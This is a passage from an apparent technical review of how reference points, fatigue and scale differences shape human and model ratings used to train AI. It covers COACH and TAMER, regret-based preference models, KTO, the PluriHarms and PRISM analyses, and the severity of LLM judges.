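
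Lyu and colleagues had people judge 600 dots with feedback after every dot and another 600 without any. In each block, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. The analysis covered 51 people. They became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue without feedback, as in Levari's experiments, but less willing with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they answer "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more reluctant to answer "blue".

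The order of the blocks mattered too. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who began without feedback widened the category when rounded shapes became rare. Those who began with feedback kept the strict standard they had learned and did not widen the category in their second block. A rater who moves from one project to another might carry over a standard in the same way.

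Companies that train raters by checking their answers therefore can't assume that the checks keep raters' standards constant. The checks could stop raters from flagging too many borderline answers but lead them to miss harmful ones instead. However, Lyu's participants got feedback on every item, so a company that checks one answer in fifty may see a much weaker effect.

Single items also influence the next judgment. When people identify tones or lengths in laboratories, their responses tend to shift toward the previous item (assimilation) and away from earlier ones (contrast), even when the mix of items is stable. Because these effects point in opposite directions, a good answer will not necessarily get a higher rating for following a bad one.

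Language models that rate answers may behave differently from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network with a short-term memory to sort numbers into high and low. When high numbers became rare, it classified too many numbers as low, the more common category. The network was tiny and had learned from correct labels, so it is weak evidence about how a large language model scores essays. But it suggests that learning from a sequence does not automatically produce the human pattern.

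### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's standard may also move because the rater is tired, upset or under pressure. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) define a rater state shift as a systematic and lasting change in a rater's attention, mood or emotional control during the work. The shift becomes a confound when the recorded preference reflects that state instead of a stable judgment of the answers. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation.

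The argument uses a simple average. Suppose a rater in a normal state prefers answer A to answer B with probability p₀, and the strained state changes this by δ. If a fraction f of all judgments come from strained raters, the preference in the pooled data is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions doesn't remove the three extra percentage points. A reward model that fits this preference exactly would score A about 0.12 higher than B, when it should score them equally.

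Training on the reward model can enlarge the difference. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting version. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal trained model's odds of producing A instead of B are e^(0.12/λ) times the starting version's odds. With λ = 0.1, the three-point difference multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

Raters who share a contractor, a schedule and the same distressing material may also shift their ratings together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with judgments correlated at 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. A standard test of a reward model, which checks its predictions against judgments held back from training, would miss the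 shift if those judgments came from the same strained raters.

All these numbers are illustrations, and the size of the effect in real feedback is unknown. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, with little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their work as a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. The most direct test would measure whether raters' preferences for validating answers grow with their exposure to distressing content, but only companies with records of individual raters can run it. If those preferences stayed stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, the hypothesis would look much weaker.

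### Fixed standards and moving standards

Subtracting a fixed offset can correct for a stable personal standard, but not for one that shifts during the work. Ann, the lenient rater from the earlier example, had an offset of 50. Suppose instead that her offset is 60 in the morning, when most of the answers she sees are poor, and 40 in the afternoon, when most are good. Her average offset is still 50, so the usual correction subtracts 50 from every score. This leaves her morning scores 10 points too high and her afternoon scores 10 points too low. If she rated system A in the morning and system B in the afternoon, A has an undeserved 20-point advantage after the correction.

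The simplest remedy is to shuffle the two systems' answers together throughout the day, so that both get the same mix of generous and harsh scoring. A company can also estimate a separate offset for each session, though that requires more answers scored by several raters. To detect a drift shared by the whole pool of raters, the company needs to put some answers back in the queue later and check whether their scores have changed.

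Even a separate offset for each session is only an approximation. In the two sets of five items, the items worth 10 and 90 get judgments of 0 and 1 both times, while the item worth 40 moves by a quarter of the scale. Levari and colleagues found a similar pattern with the dots, where judgments changed in the middle of the spectrum and hardly at all at the ends. Adding or subtracting a constant would correct the borderline items but distort the clear ones. This is a serious weakness because companies often need human judgment most for borderline answers.

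Frame-of-reference training could help with both problems because it gives raters a shared set of examples to compare with. But a single course at the start may not be enough, since warning Levari's participants or telling them to be consistent did little. Showing raters the examples again while they work seems a sensible precaution.

### When the reference point belongs in the score

Some judgments should depend on context. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who reasonably accepts speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out. But a radiologist who starts seeing tumors in healthy tissue because real tumors have become rare is making a mistake.

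Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, draw a related distinction between tasks with an objective truth, such as finding a tumor, and tasks without one, such as rating jokes. A rater's expectations have no bearing on whether a claim in an answer is false, but they may well matter to whether the answer was satisfying. Still, a task being subjective does not justify every influence on its scores. For example, a joke may seem funnier after ten bad ones, but a company choosing jokes for users who will see only one should not want its ratings to reflect that effect.

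A user who expected an assistant to book a flight and got a list of airlines is disappointed, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's model that disappointment is part of the user's well-being. Removing it from the rating would discard information the company presumably wants. Yet Kőszegi and Rabin doubt that choices based on gains and losses always track well-being, because people tend to look at one loss in isolation and underestimate how quickly they will get used to it. A harsh rating on the first day may therefore exaggerate how much the user will mind after a month.

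There is much less reason to keep the effect of reference points when paid raters judge answers on behalf of other people. A rater's opinion about what is good enough includes standards they can defend, such as what a competent lawyer would have written, but not the order of answers in their queue, because the users who receive those answers never see the queue. A rough way to check whether a score reflects such a standard or the queue order is to show the rater the same answer in a different context and ask whether they stand by their first score.

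Raters might sincerely believe a rating that a reference point has shifted. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that changing the mix of colors altered how similar the colors looked to people, even when nobody asked them to sort the colors into categories. So context can change what people perceive as well as the label they choose. A rater who has read a hundred excellent answers may sincerely find the next one poor, while a user who hasn't read the other hundred may find it good.

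## Do people judge an AI agent against what they expect of it?

Some AI systems learn from a person who watches them act and praises or scolds each step, much as one trains a dog. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide whether the praise measures how good the action was or how much better it was than the system's usual behavior. If trainers compare an action with usual behavior, their reference point moves as the system improves, and an action they praised in the first week may get no praise in the second.

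### TAMER and COACH

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, treats praise as a measure of how good an action is, regardless of what the agent usually does. An agent is a system that acts step by step, such as a robot or a game player. TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for every action in every situation, and the agent then picks the action with the highest prediction. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) note a practical advantage in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*: the trainer can stop giving feedback once the model has enough examples.

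MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed a different reading and an algorithm to go with it, COACH. They took praise as a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's current behavior. Reinforcement learning already had a name for this quantity, the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Q is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows π. V is the expected total if it follows π from *s* onward. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than the agent's average choice in that situation and negative when it is worse.

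COACH puts the trainer's feedback *f* where the advantage would normally go in a standard learning rule:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the agent's behavior, α is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes action *a* more likely. Praise moves the agent in that direction, scolding moves it the opposite way, and silence (f = 0) changes nothing. Dividing by π(s,a) makes up for the fact that rare actions get feedback less often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the agent ends up with a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer can't see the policy, of course, and has to guess it from watching.

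### Three dogs on the same detour

To test which reading fits people better, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told the workers that earlier training had made their dog bad, alright or good, and showed them examples of each. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 (which included a mild electric shock) to 50 (which included treats).

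Each worker watched three walks. The first two were bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group, but the third was always the detour. The ratings of its first step differed:

| First two walks | Mean rating of the detour's first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many workers took part, but the difference between the bad-dog group and each of the other two was statistically significant. Fatigue can't explain this result, because all three groups had watched the same number of walks, though it could explain why earlier researchers saw trainers praise less as training went on.

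The advantage function doesn't fit the numbers perfectly, though. A dog that always takes the detour gains nothing over its usual behavior by taking it again, so the rating in the alright group should have been about zero. It was clearly negative, perhaps because the workers also compared the detour with the shorter route they knew about. The group that had seen a good dog should also have given the harshest ratings, but it didn't. The experiment shows that ratings depend on what an agent did before, which refutes TAMER's reading, but it doesn't show that people rate by the advantage.

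The praise may also have been a teaching tactic. Professional animal trainers learn to reward a poor action when it improves on a worse one, and to punish that same action later. So a worker who rewarded a formerly bad dog for taking the detour may still have thought the detour was poor. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Treiman and co-authors in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment because they believed their answers would train a system, so a low score in that setting may not reflect a low opinion.

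### How fading praise can undo a good habit

Suppose the shortest route is worth 10 points, the detour 6 and crossing the green squares 0. The dog begins by always crossing the green squares and gradually switches to the shortest route. A trainer who follows the advantage function subtracts the average value of the dog's current behavior from the value of each action:

| Share of walks on the shortest route | Average value | Feedback for the shortest route | Feedback for the detour |
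|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +10 | +6 |
| 50% | 5 | +5 | +1 |
| 90% | 9 | +1 | −3 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −4 |

Now suppose the dog treats each signal as a fixed value of the action and averages the signals for each route. It tried the detour once at the start and got 6. For the shortest route it has received 10, then 5, then 1, which average 5.3. The detour now has the higher average, so the dog goes back to it, although the trainer has only ever praised the shortest route. Under COACH, all three signals make the shortest route more likely, and a zero leaves its probability unchanged.

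MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same failure on a real robot running TAMER. They taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using a burst of rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one reward for this, and it then drove forward. That reward was so much smaller than the earlier burst that it pulled the predicted value of staying still below the predicted value of moving.

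Their simulations suggest that neither algorithm is better in general. With feedback computed from the advantage function, COACH learned best, and 29% of the TAMER runs showed no improvement in 100 attempts. With feedback that depended only on the action, both did well and TAMER was slightly ahead. On the robot, COACH learned five behaviors in under two minutes each. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who gradually reduced the praise on purpose, so this is weak evidence of how ordinary people would train it. Two years later Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to deep neural networks, which learned tasks in Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback.

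### Judging against the best that was possible

People might instead compare an agent's behavior with the best it could have done. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied this with choices between two short clips of behavior. Most researchers had assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, which they define, for tasks without chance events, as

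regret = best value possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best value possible from the end)

Suppose an agent loses one point per step and starts ten steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. But the best possible result from the start is −10, and the agent that walked away can now do no better than −2 − 12 = −14. Its regret is therefore 4, while the other agent's is 0. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses regret instead of scores, it predicts about a 98% chance that a person prefers the clip with no regret.

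In the experiment, people learned the rules of a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10 × 10 grid, then compared pairs of clips. After removing participants who misunderstood the game or paid too little attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model predicted these choices better than the total-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where pure guessing gives 0.69. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave about a 57% chance to the choice a person made, and the total-reward model about 54%. The difference is small, and both models left most of what people did unexplained.

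The total-reward model also has a theoretical flaw. Adding two points to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the model predicts the same choices. But a step that used to lose one point now earns one, so the best policy is to wander forever without reaching the goal. A developer could not tell which of these two rewards people had in mind, even with unlimited choices. Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret don't have this problem, because adding the constant changes which behavior is best and therefore the regret.

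In COACH, the benchmark rises as the agent improves, whereas the benchmark for regret stays fixed if the rater knows what the best behavior would be. A rater could plausibly know this for a van on a small grid, but that is much less plausible for a difficult legal question. A rater who bases their idea of a perfect answer on the best answers they have seen so far would still become stricter as those answers improved.

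### Wording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the model rather than the reverse. Their control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups got wordings meant to bring a particular benchmark to mind. They also tried a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place. In that version a good decision can turn out badly by chance, so regret differs from the change in expected reward, which also counts luck.

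| Question | Intended benchmark | People per group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Total reward | 9 | Small, significant shift toward it |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9 | No significant shift |
| The same question, with random tunnels | Regret | 10 | No significant shift |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?", with random tunnels | Change in expected reward | 10 | No significant shift toward it, but a significant one toward regret |

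The question about decision-making didn't reliably help. With nine or ten people per group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. The control group also already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for a shift.

Stronger interventions worked better. Displaying each clip's regret or total reward moved people's judgments toward that measure, but a developer can do this only if the true reward is already known, which makes human feedback unnecessary. Teaching ten people to calculate regret worked in the game they had practiced on but didn't carry over to a new game, whereas teaching total reward did. The participants who had learned regret reported more trouble concentrating, so the calculation may have tired them.

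These results suggest that raters don't all use one fixed benchmark, and that their benchmark depends partly on the question they are asked. If one contractor asks "Which answer is better?" and another asks "Which answer would help the user right now?", they might collect different preferences from people with the same opinions.

### Reference points in the training of language models

The distinction between regret and total reward matters less for most chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that raters usually compare single answers to one question, and for a single step the two models lead to the same training method. But reference points have also entered language model training through the formula that training optimizes.

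The best-known example is KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built on prospect theory's idea of gains and losses from a reference point. It learns from answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, and so needs no comparisons. For question *x* and answer *y*, the implied reward is

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

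This is positive if the model in training is more likely to give the answer than the starting model was. Training then tries to maximize the value

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \, \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U \, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model, β controls how quickly the value levels off, the λs are weights, and z₀ is the reference point. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, a desirable answer with r = 10 has a value of 0.73 if z₀ is 0, but only 0.50 if z₀ is 10. A model that makes answers of every kind more likely than before raises z₀ too, and gains nothing.

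The algorithm sets this reference point, not the rater. In theory, z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version. The program estimates it by taking a small batch of training examples, pairing each question with the answer to a different one, and averaging the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs (or using zero if the average is negative). Every example in the batch gets the same z₀, whoever rated it. Ethayarajh and colleagues remark that people's own reference points would also be influenced too much by the outputs they had recently judged, but a rater may not have recently seen the answers in the batch.

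KTO therefore doesn't correct for leniency. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that developers who have scores could treat answers scoring above some threshold as desirable. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben agree on the quality of answer 3 but score it 70 and 50. With a threshold of 60, the answer would be labelled desirable based on Ann's score and undesirable based on Ben's, so training would push the model both toward and away from the same answer.

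The reference point helps training. Without it, one model's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 49.5% on grade-school math problems and from 52.6% to 49.0% on hard reasoning tasks. But this isn't evidence that the formula describes people. In Kahneman and Tversky's gambling experiments, the typical person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. By contrast, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when desirable answers had between one and one and a half times as much total weight as undesirable ones.

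In 2024 KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, and it has continued to perform well since. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extended regret to the steps within an answer. For each step, its method, RePO, compares the best result possible from that point with the result of taking the step and letting the model that wrote the answer continue. The resulting score is DPO's score minus a penalty for how much the rest of the answer differs from the ideal.

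RePO mostly beat DPO and was about level with KTO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RePO's win rate on one chat benchmark was 55%, compared with 52% for KTO and 33% for DPO. On another, KTO led RePO by 64% to 60%. The chat training used about 16,000 synthetic preferences, the math preferences ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, and language models judged the chat results. The experiments show that regret makes a useful training formula, but not that people judge chatbot answers by regret. On that question, Kim and colleagues rely on general findings in psychology.

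### Do raters grow stricter as models improve?

If raters scored purely by the advantage function, an agent's average score would be zero however good or bad it was, because V is the average of Q over the agent's own choices. Such ratings could guide training, because they show which actions to encourage, but they could not show that this year's model is better than last year's. Real raters are unlikely to adjust their standards so completely, but even a partial adjustment would hide some of the progress.

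*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) offers some evidence that people's standards shift as an agent learns. Ji and Chen analyzed feedback from 50 people who had watched agents learn three games for five or ten minutes each. They suspected that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to pursue the goal. To check, they plotted clips by similarity and found that the same person often rated similar clips very differently, though this was less clear in a bowling game. That fits a rising standard, but lapses of attention would produce the same pattern, and the plots don't show whether the lower ratings came later.

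Their remedy was to compare only clips from the same five seconds, because a person's standard has little time to change in that window. Each window holds ten clips, which gives 45 comparisons, and small differences count as ties. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these comparisons did better than models trained on the raw scores. Again, this would be expected if standards drift, but the method also gets more training data from each rating, which could explain some of the gain.

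It is uncertain how much of this applies to chat models. The people in these experiments watched one agent learn and could see how it usually behaved. A paid rater may see answers from several unnamed models in an hour and not know which is newest. Range-frequency theory and the evidence on users' expectations both suggest that standards could rise, but neither shows that raters have become stricter from one generation of models to the next.

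A company could test this the same way one checks for drift within a project, by putting an older model's answers back in the queue unlabeled. If the instructions were the same, lower scores than the first time would suggest that raters had become stricter. Including some of the original raters would help, since a new group might simply be more severe.

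## How large are scale differences in the feedback used for AI?

A company can distinguish a rise in standards from a more severe group of raters only if it records who gave each score. Much of the evidence about human raters comes from PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets that include such records.

For the PRISM dataset, released in 2024, about 1,500 people in 75 countries chatted with language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. Because they wrote their own questions, two raters hardly ever scored the same answer. Someone whose scores average 80 may be lenient, or may have asked questions that the models handled well.

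*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) makes raters easier to compare by having 100 people score the same 150 chatbot prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues gave raters an example for each end of the scale: a question about the weather in Seattle and a question about how to traffic children across borders. Since everyone scored the same prompts, a difference between two raters' averages can't come from the prompts. It can still come from their values, because Li and colleagues told raters to use their own values in placing prompts between the two examples, and deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

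### Do people score the same thing the same way twice?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used both datasets to test whether ratings reflect stable opinions at all. They reasoned that a person with a stable opinion should give similar things similar scores. To find similar prompts, they used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists using a measure that equals 1 for identical prompts. They kept pairs that the same person had scored and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

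| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |
| Average gap between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people, and in four of the seven the prompts differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks which personal details it records. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the second more harmful, but a rater who scores it 20 points higher, as they expect, still counts as inconsistent. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs are of this kind.

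The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they measure inconsistency more cleanly. Raters' two scores were more than 15 points apart in 29% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average across all raters also differed, at 80 for the first version and 65 for the second, so some of the inconsistency is a shared reaction to words such as "ignoring alarms".

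In PRISM, the matching relied on the prompts, so a rater may have had good reason to score the two answers in a pair differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer. A wider search with the same similarity threshold probably has the same weakness. It found 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. The median rater's 56% seems to come from this wider search, since it is far above 20%.

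The best evidence of noise is a set of 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores were 15 to 90 points apart, and 35 on average. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning the rater had no opinion but had to enter a number. In 14 others, they thought the rater had made up an opinion on the spot. For instance, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which might seem balanced or evasive.

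The researchers guessed these labels from the content, and a moving reference point could explain some of the same cases. A rater might give a greeting 100 after several useless replies and 10 after several brilliant ones. We also can't tell from the 44 cases how common such changes are, because the researchers selected them for their large score gaps and don't report how many identical answers got nearly the same score twice.

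### Do steadier raters see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency doesn't average out over many raters as purely random noise would, because the less consistent raters in PluriHarms also gave lower harm scores.

For this analysis they used a different measure of consistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

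$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores picked at random}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the rater gives similar scores to everything in a theme, while a ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset.

Raters whose ratios were below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the others. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The researchers also simulated votes by five raters on whether each prompt was harmful, counting a score above 50 as a yes. They report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

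That percentage is hard to reproduce. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 flips when only the more consistent half of raters votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, but the two counts together come to 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from. Some flips are also unavoidable, because removing the people who score 13 points lower pushes borderline prompts above 50, whether those people were careless or just less worried.

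The link between consistency and high scores might itself be partly a scale effect, since someone who scores everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The ratio partly deals with this by dividing by the rater's own spread. If a rater squeezes every score into the range from 80 to 100, both variances shrink and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio doesn't deal with scores that hit the top of the scale. Suppose two raters agree about eight prompts, but one scores everything 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100:

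| | Violence prompts | Ratio | Privacy prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scorer | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.14 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 0.14 |
| Higher scorer | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.26 |

The higher scorer looks perfectly consistent about violence and less consistent about privacy. The overall effect depends on how many themes get scores near the top of the scale. With two themes like violence and one like privacy, the higher scorer's average ratio would be 0.10 and the lower scorer's 0.17, although their opinions are identical. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a test for this effect, such as repeating the analysis without scores near 0 or 100.

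Their other results suggest that scores differ less near an end of the scale because they have less room to vary. In a pair of prompts about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which scored 6 on average, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. In the two reworded pairs with averages between 48 and 80, the share was 22% to 24%.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that prompts on the same theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so varied scores may be correct. A rater who gives a 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and a 90 to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, but looks inconsistent next to a rater who gives an 80 to everything about self-harm. The "consistent" raters may be reacting to the topic, which would also explain why they see more harm. In that case, the 13-point gap would reflect a substantive disagreement about whether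 an alarming subject makes a request harmful.

The published figures do allow an estimate of how far apart the raters are. The t-statistic for the 13.2-point gap is 5.31. With about 50 raters in each group, raters' averages must have a standard deviation within each group of

$$\frac{13.2}{5.31 \times \sqrt{1/50 + 1/50}} \approx 12.4$$

With the difference between the groups included, the spread in averages across all raters is about 14 points. If the averages follow a bell curve, about a third of raters are more than 14 points above or below the overall average. Noise adds little to this spread, since each average covers 150 prompts. But the spread reflects differences in raters' values as well as in how they use the scale, so offsets alone probably vary less.

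### How much does a rater's background explain?

Knowing who the raters are helps little in predicting how high they score. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores. People who used social media more or had seen more toxic content online gave higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. When Li and colleagues let the traits act in combination, so that education could matter more for some people than for others, the share rose to 6.9%, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

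As Li and colleagues point out, traits could never explain much of the total variation, because most of it is between prompts. But traits also leave most of the differences between raters unexplained. Raters' averages have a standard deviation of 14 points, which is a variance of about 196, and scores between 0 and 100 can't have a variance above 2,500. So differences between raters make up at least about 8% of the total variation, and the 2.3% is less than a third of that. The 6.9% is higher, but that model uses 24 predictors to describe 100 people, so some of its fit is probably chance.

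A link between a trait and high scores also doesn't show whether people with that trait see more harm or just use bigger numbers. Differences between topics are more informative, because a fixed offset raises every score equally. Li and colleagues found that people who put more weight on authority and power reacted more strongly to sexual content and less to harm to children. That looks like a difference in values, although the effects were small.

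In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by measuring "responsiveness to severity", where severity means how bad a safety violation is, not how low a rater scores. They compare each rater's scores with a yes-or-no verdict on whether each item is a violation. The verdict comes either from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. One part of the measure checks whether items with higher scores are more likely to be violations, and the other checks whether the rater gives violations higher scores than safe items. The measure doesn't assume that raters' scales are related by a straight line, as the simple equation with an offset and a slope does.

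The measure does not fully remove scale effects. A score that the rater never gives adds nothing to the first part, so a rater can reach the maximum there only by using the whole scale. A rater who ranks every item correctly but uses only the middle of the scale would therefore seem less responsive than one who uses all the numbers. A rater with unusual values would also seem unresponsive if the verdicts come from the crowd.

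A related study of images, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), found that women tended to give scores of 3 and above more often than men, yet disagreed slightly less with expert raters. If women had only scored every image higher by the same amount, they would probably have flagged more of the images that experts considered safe. The result suggests a real difference in sensitivity, at least to what the experts considered unsafe.

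Companies can't identify unreliable raters by their background either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in raters' inconsistency ratios, so a company can't fix its ratings by recruiting a particular kind of person.

An item's content is a somewhat better guide to how much its ratings will vary. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict the variance of each comment's ratings from its text. The best correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. The study measured variance around each comment's average rating, so a lenient and a severe rater with the same opinion also counted as disagreeing. Each comment had only about 4 to 11 ratings, so its measured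 variance depends partly on which raters it got.

### Do language models avoid the problem?

Companies often replace human raters with language models, which don't get tired and can score everything, but different models also use the scale differently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from four providers each score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, the most lenient model (Llama 3.3 70B) scored 30 points above the human raters and the most severe (Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points on the same essays.

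The usual check on a model judge is its correlation with human scores, which would have missed this. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. The variation in the models' scores divides up as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Severity of the model | 16.7% |
| Model's view of a particular essay or topic | 15.3% |
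| Differences between repeated runs | 7.8% |

The share due to severity is close to the 17% to 22% that leniency accounted for among supervisors at a British manufacturer.

On a set of English essays, the averages of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of 11 models covered 15% to 33% of it. Eleven raters will naturally cover a wider range than two, but the models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the one implied by the two humans. This comparison is demanding because the humans had been trained on the same scoring guide. The untrained raters in PluriHarms had a standard deviation of about 14% of the scale, compared with 6% for the models on the Brazilian essays, although judging harm by one's own values leaves more room to differ.

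Averaging repeated runs makes a model's score more stable but does not make the model more or less severe. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Sunkavalli set it to zero, the variation fell sharply, but each model's average score moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

Upgrading a model can greatly change how harshly it scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that upgraded its judge between two exams could mistake this change for a large decline or improvement in its students' writing. A company has the same problem if it upgrades its judge between scoring last year's chatbot and this year's.

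Paraphrasing the scoring guide also changed the models' order from lenient to severe, considerably in English though barely in Portuguese. A company therefore can't measure a model's severity once and apply the result to every task.

Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and methods in advance, though only the author's own records establish the date. Two predictions failed, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. One was that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with humans, but no change was larger than chance could explain. Severity may therefore matter little when choosing between judges, but it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the scores themselves, for instance to pass or fail an essay.

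The direction of the bias depends on the task. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on a severity scale they had calibrated with human ratings of hate speech. Every model was less severe than the median human, which on this scale means more inclined to rate text as hateful. The estimates ranged from −0.18 log-odds for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about 1.2 times those of a rater at zero, and Llama's were about 3.6 times.

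More capable models tended to rate more severely, which brought them closer to the typical human. The correlation between capability and severity was 0.52, equivalent to about 27% of the variation in severity. Models from the same company could still differ widely, so neither capability nor company is a substitute for measuring severity.

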